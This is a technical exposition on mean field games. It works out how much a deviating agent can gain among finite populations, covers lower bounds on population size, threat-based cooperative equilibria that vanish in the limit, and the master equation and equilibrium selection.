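For 10,000 agents in the Left-Right game, the general proof guarantees only that no agent can gain more than about 1, or 3% of the total penalty, by deviating. Eich and colleagues measure exploitability in the infinite population and give no figures for finite N, but the game is simple enough to work them out by hand.

Suppose all N agents draw their starting sides independently and follow the equilibrium found earlier, in which everyone goes right until t* ≈ 0.91 and then stays. The rates don't depend on the crowd, so the agents move independently. At any time after t*, each is on the left with probability 1/3.

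### A deviator who sees only its own state

Eich and colleagues count all N agents in the empirical distribution, so a deviator adds 1/N to the fraction on whichever side it is on. The other N − 1 agents contribute (N − 1)/(3N) to the left on average, and twice as much to the right. After t*, the deviator's expected reward per unit of time is therefore

−2[(N − 1)/(3N) + 1/N] = −2/3 − 4/(3N) on the left, and

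−[2(N − 1)/(3N) + 1/N] = −2/3 − 1/(3N) on the right.

The right is better by 1/N, so the best local deviation is to keep trying to go right after t*. This changes something only if the deviator is still on the left at t*, which has probability 1/3. Of the remaining 49.1 units of time, it spends 5 waiting to cross, on average, and has the advantage for the other 44.1. Its expected gain is

(1/3) × 44.1 × 1/N = 14.7/N,

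or 0.15 with 100 agents and 0.0015 with 10,000.

The deviator's whole gain comes from its own contribution to the fractions. In the convention of Gomes and colleagues, where an agent responds only to the others, a local deviator would gain nothing, because the rewards are linear in the fractions and the other agents' fractions are on average exactly equal to the mean field.

### A deviator who watches the others

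After t* the others no longer move, so a chance imbalance lasts until the end of the game. If K of them are on the left, the right is better for the deviator by

3K/N − 1 + 2/N

per unit of time. This advantage has mean 1/N and a standard deviation of about √(2/N), which is 0.14 for N = 100. For example, if 40 of the other 99 agents are on the left, the right is better by 0.22. A deviator who is on the left at t* then gains 44.1 × 0.22 = 9.7 by crossing.

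To find the average gain, note that the imbalance goes either way about equally often. When the left is too full, the deviator is there with probability 1/3, and when the right is too full, it is there with probability 2/3. It is therefore on the worse side half the time. The average size of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the advantage has an average size of 1.13/√N. The expected gain is about

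44.1 × 1/2 × 1.13/√N = 24.9/√N,

or 2.5 with 100 agents and 0.25 with 10,000. (Corrections of order 1/N lower the first figure to 2.4.) Reacting to the imbalance before t* as well would add less than 2%.

The deviator can do this without observing the whole population. An agent on the left receives −2 times the fraction on the left, so it can infer the imbalance from its own reward. I would therefore use the larger figure for most real applications, unless agents learn their rewards only after the game.

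Much of the imbalance comes from the random start. If exactly 40% of the agents start on the left, the only randomness at t* is in who has crossed. The variance is then a quarter of what it was, and the gain halves to 12.4/√N.

### Same mean field, smaller error

Suppose that after t* the others follow the equilibrium policy that keeps agents moving, in which they try to change state always in L and half the time in R. Agents then leave L at rate 0.2 and R at rate 0.1. The fraction in L has the same mean and variance as before, but an imbalance fades at rate 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

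If the right is currently better by δ, the value of being there is

D = ∫_0^∞ e^(−0.2s) e^(−0.3s) δ ds = 2δ,

ignoring the last few units of the game. Against a frozen crowd it would be 5δ. By following the policy, an agent on the left makes a mistake half the time, when it should stay and tries to leave. An agent on the right does the wrong thing with probability one half whichever side is better. The average loss per unit of time is

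(1/3)(1/2)(0.2)|D| + (2/3)(1/2)(0.2)|D| = 0.1|D|.

Since |D| averages 2 × 1.13/√N, the gain is 0.226/√N per unit of time. The end of the game removes about 2 of the 49.1 units of time, so the total gain is 10.6/√N.

The next table also shows how many agents it takes to bring each gain down to 1% of the total penalty of 33.3.

| Deviator | Others after t* | Gain | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N for a gain of 1% |
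|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Stay or keep moving | 14.7/N | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 44 |
| Informed | Keep moving | 10.6/√N | 1.1 | 0.11 | 1,000 |
| Informed | Stay | 24.9/√N | 2.5 | 0.25 | 5,600 |
| Bound from the general proof | Either | 100/√N + 200/N | 12 | 1.0 | 91,000 |

Both equilibrium policies give the agents who follow them the same expected reward, but an informed agent who deviates gains less than half as much when the others keep moving.

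With a fee of 0.01 per unit of time for trying to change sides, staying after t* is essentially the only equilibrium behaviour in the limit, and the policy that keeps agents moving has an exploitability of about 0.33. But with 100 agents, an informed deviator can gain at most 1.4 against that policy and about 2.4 against the equilibrium, so the policy that keeps agents moving is the better approximate equilibrium. With 10,000 agents, the equilibrium is better.

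A policy could also respond to imbalances directly. *Asymptotic Nash Equilibria of Finite-State Ergodic Markovian Mean Field Games* (Cohen and Zell, 2024) compares a policy that does this with one that doesn't, in a game with two states. Each agent chooses a jump rate a between 1 and 3, and its penalty is 4(a − 2)² plus the fraction of agents in its state. In the mean field equilibrium, half the agents are in each state and everyone jumps at rate 2. The policy that responds to imbalances comes from the equation for the equilibrium value at every population distribution, and under it agents leave the fuller state faster.

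Cohen and Zell found that the informed policy keeps the population closer to an even split and lowers each agent's average cost, though they describe the saving as marginal. They approximated the policy with a neural network and did not prove that the approximation is accurate, but the result is in the direction one would expect.

### Why the rate is sometimes 1/N and sometimes 1/√N

The population fractions always fluctuate by about 1/√N. A local deviator chooses its actions without knowing the direction of the fluctuation, so the good and bad cases cancel to first order. If the reward is a smooth function of the fractions, the remaining effect is proportional to the variance, which is of order 1/N. An informed deviator can adapt its actions to each fluctuation, so the first-order effect, of order 1/√N, does not cancel.

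This is why Basna and colleagues, who consider only local deviations and smooth rewards, can get a bound of order 1/N. Cohen and Zell describe a result of Cohen and Huffman that gives the same order for averages over time-varying populations. In Cohen and Zell's model, if a function of the population has a Lipschitz gradient, its expected value is within C/N of its mean field value, with the same C at all times.

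Smoothness matters even for a deviator who doesn't observe the other agents. Suppose we add a penalty of |3μ(L) − 1| to the left side of the Left-Right game. The penalty is zero at μ(L) = 1/3, and going right until t* and then staying is still an equilibrium in the limit. But with N agents, the penalty averages 1.13/√N, because a fluctuation in either direction makes it positive. A local deviator who keeps trying to go right therefore gains about (1/3) × 44.1 × 1.13/√N = 16.6/√N.

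The error shrinks even more slowly when rewards are less smooth. *A rank based mean field game in the strong formulation* (2016) studies players who are rewarded for their rank in the population. If two ranks differ by d, their rewards differ by at most a constant times d^α. A player's rank among N players differs from its rank in the limit by about 1/√N, so the error is of order N^(−α/2). With α = 1/2 this is N^(−1/4), as in the earlier example of a square-root reward.

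With a continuum of states, the rate can also depend on dimension. Yardim and colleagues, in a survey of such bounds, list a 2013 result by Carmona and Delarue of order N^(−1/(d+4)) for agents who diffuse in d dimensions. In finite-state games, the number of states affects the constant but not the exponent.

### Longer games

The gains in the Left-Right game grow linearly with the horizon. In a long game, a local deviator gains about (T − 6)/(3N), and an informed one facing agents who stay gains about 0.56(T − 6)/√N. The total penalty also grows linearly, so the gain levels off as a share of the penalty. With 100 agents and a very long horizon, an informed deviator reduces its penalty by about 8%.

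When the transition rates depend on how agents are distributed across states, the general error bound grows exponentially with the time horizon. This bound is too loose for the small botnet model, where disturbances die out.

But a population can also amplify its own fluctuations. Let half of all agents start on each side, and let an agent cross at a rate equal to the square of the fraction on the other side, whatever it does. Its only decision is whether to bet that the population is uneven. Not betting pays 0, and betting pays

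(μ(L) − μ(R))² − 0.1

per unit of time. In the limit the population stays evenly split, so every bet loses 0.1 and the only equilibrium is never to bet.

If y is the fraction on the left, the forward equation is dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2y − 1). An even split is a solution, but a small imbalance grows like e^(t/2). If the N agents' initial states are drawn independently, the expected squared imbalance, including the noise from their jumps, is about 2e^t/N as long as this is small.

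With 10,000 agents, it passes 0.1 at around time 6.5, and a few units later nearly everyone is usually on one side. An agent who bets from time 6.5 until time 50 gains about 36 in expectation, without observing anybody. With a million agents, betting becomes worthwhile at time 11.1, and the gain is still about 32. Each hundredfold increase in N delays this by only ln 100 ≈ 4.6 units. The population would need nearly 10^23 agents to make betting unprofitable throughout the 50 units.

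The failure in this example is due to the instability of the even split. Jumps and kinks play no part, because all the functions are polynomials. A quick check is to linearise the forward equation around the computed mean field. If small disturbances grow at rate g, the mean field is reliable only up to a time of about ln N/(2g).

### Lower bounds on the number of agents

Yardim and colleagues proved the first explicit lower bounds of this kind, in discrete time. For a horizon of H steps, they construct a game with six states, two actions and Lipschitz rates and rewards. Unless N is at least a constant times 2^H, an agent can gain an amount proportional to H by deviating from the mean field equilibrium. For 50 steps, this threshold is on the order of 10^15 agents.

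The mechanism is the same as in the betting game. Half the population starts on each side, and every second step the agents are assigned new sides, with probabilities that exaggerate the current imbalance. In the equilibrium of the infinite-population limit, agents choose both actions with equal probability and the split stays even. With N agents, an initial imbalance of about 1/√N grows fivefold every two steps. For 10,000 agents, it becomes large after roughly six steps, and soon everyone is on the same side. From then on, the equilibrium policy loses a fixed amount per step.

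Yardim and colleagues remark that another policy, constant in time, has exploitability per step at most of order log N/H in this game. So the N agents do have a good approximate equilibrium, but solving the mean field game doesn't find it.

Their upper bound for the same class of games is of order

H²(1 − L^H)/((1 − L)√N),

where L is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two populations. For L above 1 it grows exponentially with H, and the lower bound shows that some such growth is unavoidable. If the transitions don't depend on the crowd, one step never increases the distance. Setting L = 1 gives a bound of order H³/√N, which is polynomial but still far more pessimistic than the linear growth in the Left-Right game.

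Even with discounting, the error can shrink very slowly as N grows. For stationary equilibria with a discount factor γ per step, Yardim and colleagues prove that the gain is at most of order (1 − γ)^(−3)/√N, provided that one step never increases the distance between two populations under any policy. Without that condition, they construct games in which the gain is at least of order N^(−log₂(1/γ)), for γ above 0.71. In these games, the imbalance takes about log₂ N steps to become large, and by then rewards are discounted by a factor of γ^(log₂ N), which equals N^(−log₂(1/γ)). With γ = 0.99, this lower bound falls by only about 6% when the population grows a hundredfold.

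The betting game behaves the same way. If rewards are discounted at rate β and there is no final time, the gain is of order N^(−β), because the imbalance takes about ln N time to develop.

### Long-run averages

If fluctuations don't accumulate, the horizon can be infinite even without discounting. Cohen and Zell consider agents who maximise their long-run average reward and prove that a mean field equilibrium is a C/√N-Nash equilibrium among N agents. A deviating agent may use the current states of all the agents. The theorem does not require a unique equilibrium, and they point out that it covers an example of Höfer and Soner with infinitely many equilibria.

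In their model agents choose their jump rates directly, from an interval that excludes zero. An agent can therefore always reach every other state, and its starting state loses its influence exponentially fast. When everyone follows the equilibrium, the expected distance between the empirical distribution and the mean field at time t is at most

C e^(−ct) × (expected initial distance) + C/√N.

The second term doesn't grow with t. In the betting game, the corresponding term grows like e^(t/2) because the crowd determines the jump rates.

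The theorem also assumes that the best rate is unique and is a Lipschitz function of the differences in value, which rules out games with finitely many actions where ties can occur. The Left-Right game fails this assumption, and it also fails the lower limit on the rates because agents can stay put for good. Its long-run error is still of the same order. An informed deviator gains an average of 0.56/√N per unit of time if the others stay after t*, and 0.23/√N if they keep moving. So the lower limit on the rates is sufficient for this kind of result but not necessary.

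### What simulations have tested

In a bachelor's thesis at the University of Pisa, *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games*, Grassi (2026) simulated a population of mobile devices. Each device's state is its battery level, and its action is how much power it transmits with. Higher power drains the battery faster, and an empty battery recharges with some probability. Grassi ran five simulations over a time horizon of 5 for each of 20 population sizes between 100 and 10,000, and recorded the largest distance between the empirical distribution and the mean field in each run.

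The thesis reports that this distance shrinks like 1/√N in two versions of the model. In one, every device keeps a fixed policy and its transitions don't depend on the crowd, so the devices are independent and this rate is expected from elementary statistics. In the other, devices interact because they sometimes imitate policies that earn more. This is a more interesting test, but a mild one, because each device can revise its policy only at rate 0.2, or once per run on average.

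Grassi measured the distance to the mean field, not how much a device could gain by deviating. That gain can differ by more than a factor of two between policies with the same fluctuations, as it does in the Left-Right game. Measuring it also requires computing the deviator's best response. In a two-state game where the others follow a fixed local policy, this is feasible even for an informed deviator, because the deviator's value depends only on the time, its own side and the number of others on the left.

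## Equilibria of the N-agent game that the limit misses

A mean field equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium of the N-agent game when N is large, but the N-agent game can also have equilibria that are far from any mean field equilibrium. Solving only the limit misses these. Whether such equilibria exist depends on what the agents can observe and on how their best responses vary.

### Local policies

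Suppose that for each N the agents follow a local policy π^N, that no agent can gain more than ε_N by switching to another local policy, and that ε_N tends to 0. Doncel and colleagues prove that every subsequence of these policies has a further subsequence that converges to a mean field Nash equilibrium.

Convergence here is weak, meaning that the average probability of each action over any fixed time interval converges. As in the existence proof, ever faster alternation between two actions converges to randomising between them. The set of local policies is compact under this convergence, so every sequence of them has a convergent subsequence. The reward J(π̂, π) is also continuous in both policies, because the forward equation smooths out fast alternation by integrating action probabilities over time.

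Let δ_N be the largest difference between J^N and J over all pairs of local policies. It tends to 0 under the conditions of the approximation theorem. For any local deviation π̂,

J(π̂, π^N) ≤ J^N(π̂, π^N) + δ_N ≤ J^N(π^N, π^N) + ε_N + δ_N ≤ J(π^N, π^N) + ε_N + 2δ_N.

The errors vanish along the convergent subsequence, and the limit π satisfies J(π̂, π) ≤ J(π, π). In the Left-Right game, every equilibrium has the same mean field, so the mean fields of the full sequence of policies π^N converge to it.

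### Cooperation that disappears in the limit

The proof fails for informed policies, and Doncel and colleagues give a counterexample based on the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent is in state C (cooperate) or D (defect), chooses one of the two as its action, and moves to the chosen state at rate 1. The reward per unit of time is −1 − 2μ(D) in C and −2μ(D) in D. Everyone starts in C, the game has no final time, and agents discount rewards at rate β.

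Being in D is always better by 1, and in an infinite population one agent's choice has no effect on μ(D). Therefore, everyone chooses D in the only mean field equilibrium.

Now let N agents use the informed policy "choose C if everyone is in C, and D otherwise". If nobody deviates, each agent receives −1 forever, which is worth −1/β. Suppose one agent moves to D. The others see this and start choosing D, so after a further time s a fraction of about 1 − e^(−s) has defected. Even if the deviator stays in D, where it is best off, it receives −2(1 − e^(−s)) per unit of time. From the moment it defects, its total is about

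−∫_0^∞ 2(1 − e^(−s)) e^(−βs) ds = −2/(β(β + 1)).

This is worse than −1/β exactly when β < 1. More impatient agents would defect, because the punishment takes about one unit of time to arrive. The deviator might try to return to C before anyone else moves, but some other agent moves after about 1/N units of time, so the deviator returns first with probability only about 1/N. The policy is therefore a Nash equilibrium for β < 1 and large N.

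With β = 0.1, cooperating is worth −10 and defecting −18.2. In the mean field equilibrium, agents who start in C expect −19.1. The difference between −10 and −19.1 does not shrink as N grows.

The published policy has a flaw that doesn't matter in equilibrium, where no agent ever has to carry out the threat. Under this policy, a lone defector keeps choosing D, although it would gain about 8/N by trying to return to C. We can fix this by having each agent look only at the others and choose C if they are all in C, and D otherwise. With β = 0.1 and at least a few dozen agents, no agent can then gain by deviating from the policy in any configuration, including those that never arise in equilibrium.

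### Why the threat needs a finite population

When one of N agents defects, the empirical distribution changes by 1/N, and under this policy the other agents respond to even the smallest change. A single defection in a continuum does not change the distribution, so the other agents do not respond to it.

Doncel and colleagues remark that the discontinuity of the policy is critical. Suppose agents instead follow a continuous policy, choosing D with probability 3μ(D), or with certainty once μ(D) is above 1/3. The fraction in D then grows like e^(2t) from a single defector, so it takes a time of about (ln N)/2 to become large. Until then the defector receives almost 0 while the others receive −1. With β = 0.1, permanent defection becomes profitable once N is around a million. Continuity does rule out this kind of cooperation in the limit, but the population may have to be very large before it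 fails.

Under the original policy, accidental slips into D would end cooperation much sooner. If agents who choose C still slipped into D at rate 0.01, the first slip among 1,000 agents would come after 0.1 units of time on average and would almost always end cooperation permanently.

In discrete time, the punishment can come in the next round because all agents can change their actions at once. Doncel and colleagues consider a repeated game in which each agent receives 1 per round if all defect and 2 if all cooperate. A lone defector among many cooperators receives about 3. The agents' strategy is to defect for k rounds and then cooperate, but to defect permanently after any deviation. With a discount factor of δ per round and rewards scaled by 1 − δ, each agent's total discounted reward is 1 + δ^k. For large N, this strategy is an equilibrium if δ is above 1/2. The folk theorem of game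 theory is roughly that sufficiently patient players can sustain any such improvement on the one-round equilibrium. In the mean field version, a free rider who always defects would receive 1 + 2δ^k, so only permanent defection remains an equilibrium.

### A version with a final time

The continuous-time prisoner's dilemma loses its cooperative equilibrium when the game has a final time. Without discounting, an agent with s units of time left loses s by cooperating and 2(s − 1 + e^(−s)) by defecting and being punished, so defecting is better when s is below 1.59. Everyone therefore defects near the end, so the threat of punishment cannot deter defection just before that, and by backward induction everyone defects from the start.

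Doncel and colleagues restore the threat by adding a third state and action, P (punish). The table gives an agent's reward per unit of time when it meets an agent in each state. The agent's actual reward is the average of these rewards over the population.

| Own state | Other in C | Other in D | Other in P |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| D | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| P | 0 | −3 | −3 |

D is the best reply to D, and P is the best reply to P, so agents have both a mild and a harsh way to finish the game. Under the policy, agents choose C before time 1 as long as everyone is in C, D from time 1 on as long as nobody is in P, and P in all other cases. Anyone who defects early faces a population in P, where the best available reward is −3 instead of −2. For large N, this deters defection if the horizon is longer than about 2.6.

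With T = 10, an agent who follows this policy expects a reward of −18.0, compared with −19.0 in the mean field equilibrium where everyone chooses D from the start. Doncel and colleagues count only one other mean field equilibrium, in which everyone chooses P. There are more, since agents can also choose D and P with probability one half each. But no mean field equilibrium gives a higher reward than −19.0, so this policy still does better than all of them.

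The claim that the policy is an exact Nash equilibrium needs a small correction. If an agent moves to D within about 1/N of time 1, the others may not reach P in time, and under the policy everyone then chooses D as if nothing had happened. This can give an agent a gain of order 1/N, so the policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε tending to 0 as N grows.

### Short horizons and convex costs

In the prisoner's dilemma, one defection lowers every other agent's value by about 9 when β = 0.1, no matter how large N is. Convergence results have to exclude such large effects.

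Gomes and colleagues do this for agents who choose their own jump rates at a uniformly convex cost. The best rates are then Lipschitz in the differences in value, so the differential equations for the N-agent game have exactly one solution and the game has exactly one symmetric equilibrium in informed policies. Let w be N times the largest change in an agent's value that another agent's move can cause. Gomes and colleagues bound w by the solution of

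dw/ds = C(1 + w + w²),

where s is the time remaining and C does not depend on N. The squared term appears because a move changes the other agents' values, which changes their jump rates, and these affect values again. The solution becomes infinite before s reaches 1.21/C, so the bound is useful only for short horizons. There, one agent's move changes values by at most a constant times 1/N, and both the empirical distribution and the values converge to the mean field solution with typical errors of order 1/√N.

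### The master equation

Later authors removed the restriction to short horizons by working with the equilibrium value as a function of the population distribution. Let W(t, x, μ) be the reward an agent in state x at time t can still expect if the distribution is μ and everyone behaves optimally from then on. Along an equilibrium path, V_t(x) = W(t, x, μ_t). The chain rule turns the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation into

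−∂W/∂t = max_u Q(t, x, u, μ) + Σ_y b(y) ∂W/∂μ(y),

where Q is the usual action value with W in place of V, and b(y) is the rate at which the forward equation changes the fraction in state y under the optimal policy. At the horizon, W equals the terminal reward. This is the master equation. Its last term accounts for the movement of the crowd, and a solution yields an informed policy for every starting distribution at once.

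The N-agent game has almost the same equation, but with the effect of single jumps of size 1/N in place of the derivatives. If W is smooth, the two equations differ by terms of order 1/N. *Convergence, Fluctuations and Large Deviations for finite state Mean Field Games* (Cecchin and Pelino, 2017) uses this to show that the average difference between the N-agent values and W is at most C/N on any finite horizon. The empirical distribution also converges to the mean field. Monotonicity is needed only to prove that a smooth solution exists.

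Bayraktar and Cohen (2017), in *Analysis of a Finite State Many Player Game Using its Master Equation*, independently obtained the same order for the values. They explain that Gomes and colleagues needed a short horizon to control how strongly the N-agent values depend on the distribution. Working with W avoids this because only W has to be smooth. They also show that the empirical distribution under the N-agent equilibrium differs by about 1/N from the one under the policy given by W, so the usual fluctuations of order 1/√N are the same in both cases to leading order.

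A smooth solution is not enough by itself. In the discounted prisoner's dilemma, the mean field equilibrium gives

W(D, μ) = −2/β + 2μ(C)/(β + 1) and W(C, μ) = W(D, μ) − 1/(β + 1),

which are linear in μ. The N-agent game nevertheless has an equilibrium with a very different value. Both convergence theorems also assume a finite horizon and a unique best jump rate that is Lipschitz in the differences in value. In the counterexamples the action set is finite, so the best action switches abruptly when a difference in value changes sign. The threat of punishment changes the sign of such a difference, and cooperating becomes optimal. With a Lipschitz response and a final time, the equations of the N-agent game have one solution, which leaves no room for a second equilibrium of this kind.

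Both papers also keep the equilibrium jump rates above a positive constant. Every configuration then occurs with positive probability, so agents cannot rely on threats that they would never have to carry out.

Höfer and colleagues studied how far uniqueness depends on continuous time. In discrete time, the N-agent game can have several Markov perfect equilibria, meaning informed policies that are optimal from every configuration. They prove that the equilibrium is unique if the time steps are short enough and the running cost is strongly convex in the jump rates, even without monotonicity. They attribute this to inertia. An agent seldom moves during a short step, so what the others choose in the same step has little effect on what is best for that agent. As the steps shrink, the equilibrium approaches the continuous-time one for any finite horizon. They also prove that it converges to the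 mean field equilibrium as N grows, but only for short steps and short horizons.

Inertia alone does not guarantee a unique Markov perfect equilibrium when there are finitely many actions and no final time. In the continuous-time prisoner's dilemma, always defecting is one such equilibrium, and the repaired policy of cooperating as long as all others do is another.

### Which of several equilibria the agents follow

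Without monotonicity, the mean field game can have several equilibria even when the N-agent game has only one. Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues (2018) solved such a case in *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games*. The game has two states, A and B, and the running reward is −a²/2 for an agent that jumps at rate a. At the end, agents in A receive m and agents in B receive −m, where m is the fraction in A minus the fraction in B, so agents want to finish in the majority state.

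If the final difference is M and the initial one is m_0, the equilibrium conditions reduce to

T²M³ + T(2 − T)M|M| + (1 − 2T)M = m_0.

If 60% of the agents start in A, so that m_0 = 0.2, this equation has three solutions when T is above about 1.02. The solutions for T = 3 are given below.

| Who moves | Fraction in A at the end | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in B move to A | 97.3% | 0.75 |
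| Agents in A move to B | 4.3% | 0.62 |
| Agents in A move to B, but more slowly | 48.0% | −0.003 |

The N-agent game has a unique symmetric equilibrium in informed policies. Cecchin and colleagues prove that in this equilibrium an agent on the majority side never moves. The majority can therefore only grow, and as N increases the agents' paths converge to the first equilibrium in the table. The error is at most a constant divided by √N, but the constant grows without bound as the initial split approaches 50–50.

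The master equation has no smooth solution here when the horizon is longer than 1/2. With 3 units of time left, being in A is worth 0.49 more than being in B if A has a tiny majority, and 0.49 less if B has it. Several functions satisfy the equation in a weaker sense that allows such jumps. The N-agent values converge to the entropy solution, which is also the standard choice for shock waves in fluids and traffic. The proof relies on the population never crossing the even split and on W being smooth on either side of it, rather than on the entropy property.

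The selected equilibrium also solves a planning problem in which one decision maker maximises the terminal value of m²/2 minus the average cost of jumping. In the example, it also gives agents the highest expected reward of the three equilibria, but Cecchin and colleagues mention a diffusion model in which the selected equilibria do not give agents the best outcome.

When exactly half the agents were expected to start on each side, the population in simulations by Cecchin and colleagues moved towards A or towards B with probability one half each. The path on which nobody moves is also a mean field equilibrium, but the agents did not follow it. In this case the limit of the N-agent game is random, although each mean field equilibrium is deterministic. Cecchin and colleagues left the proof open for this model.

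Our earlier game, where agents like company, has finitely many actions and a running reward, and the theorem does not cover it. But the strategy "go to the fuller side, and stay if the others are evenly split" is an equilibrium among N agents in that game, and it preserves the initial majority in the same way.

This kind of selection applies to agents who can see the distribution and respond to it exactly. Each of the three equilibria in the table also gives a local policy that is an ε-Nash equilibrium for large N. If agents cannot observe one another, or ignore very small gains, the population could follow any of the three.
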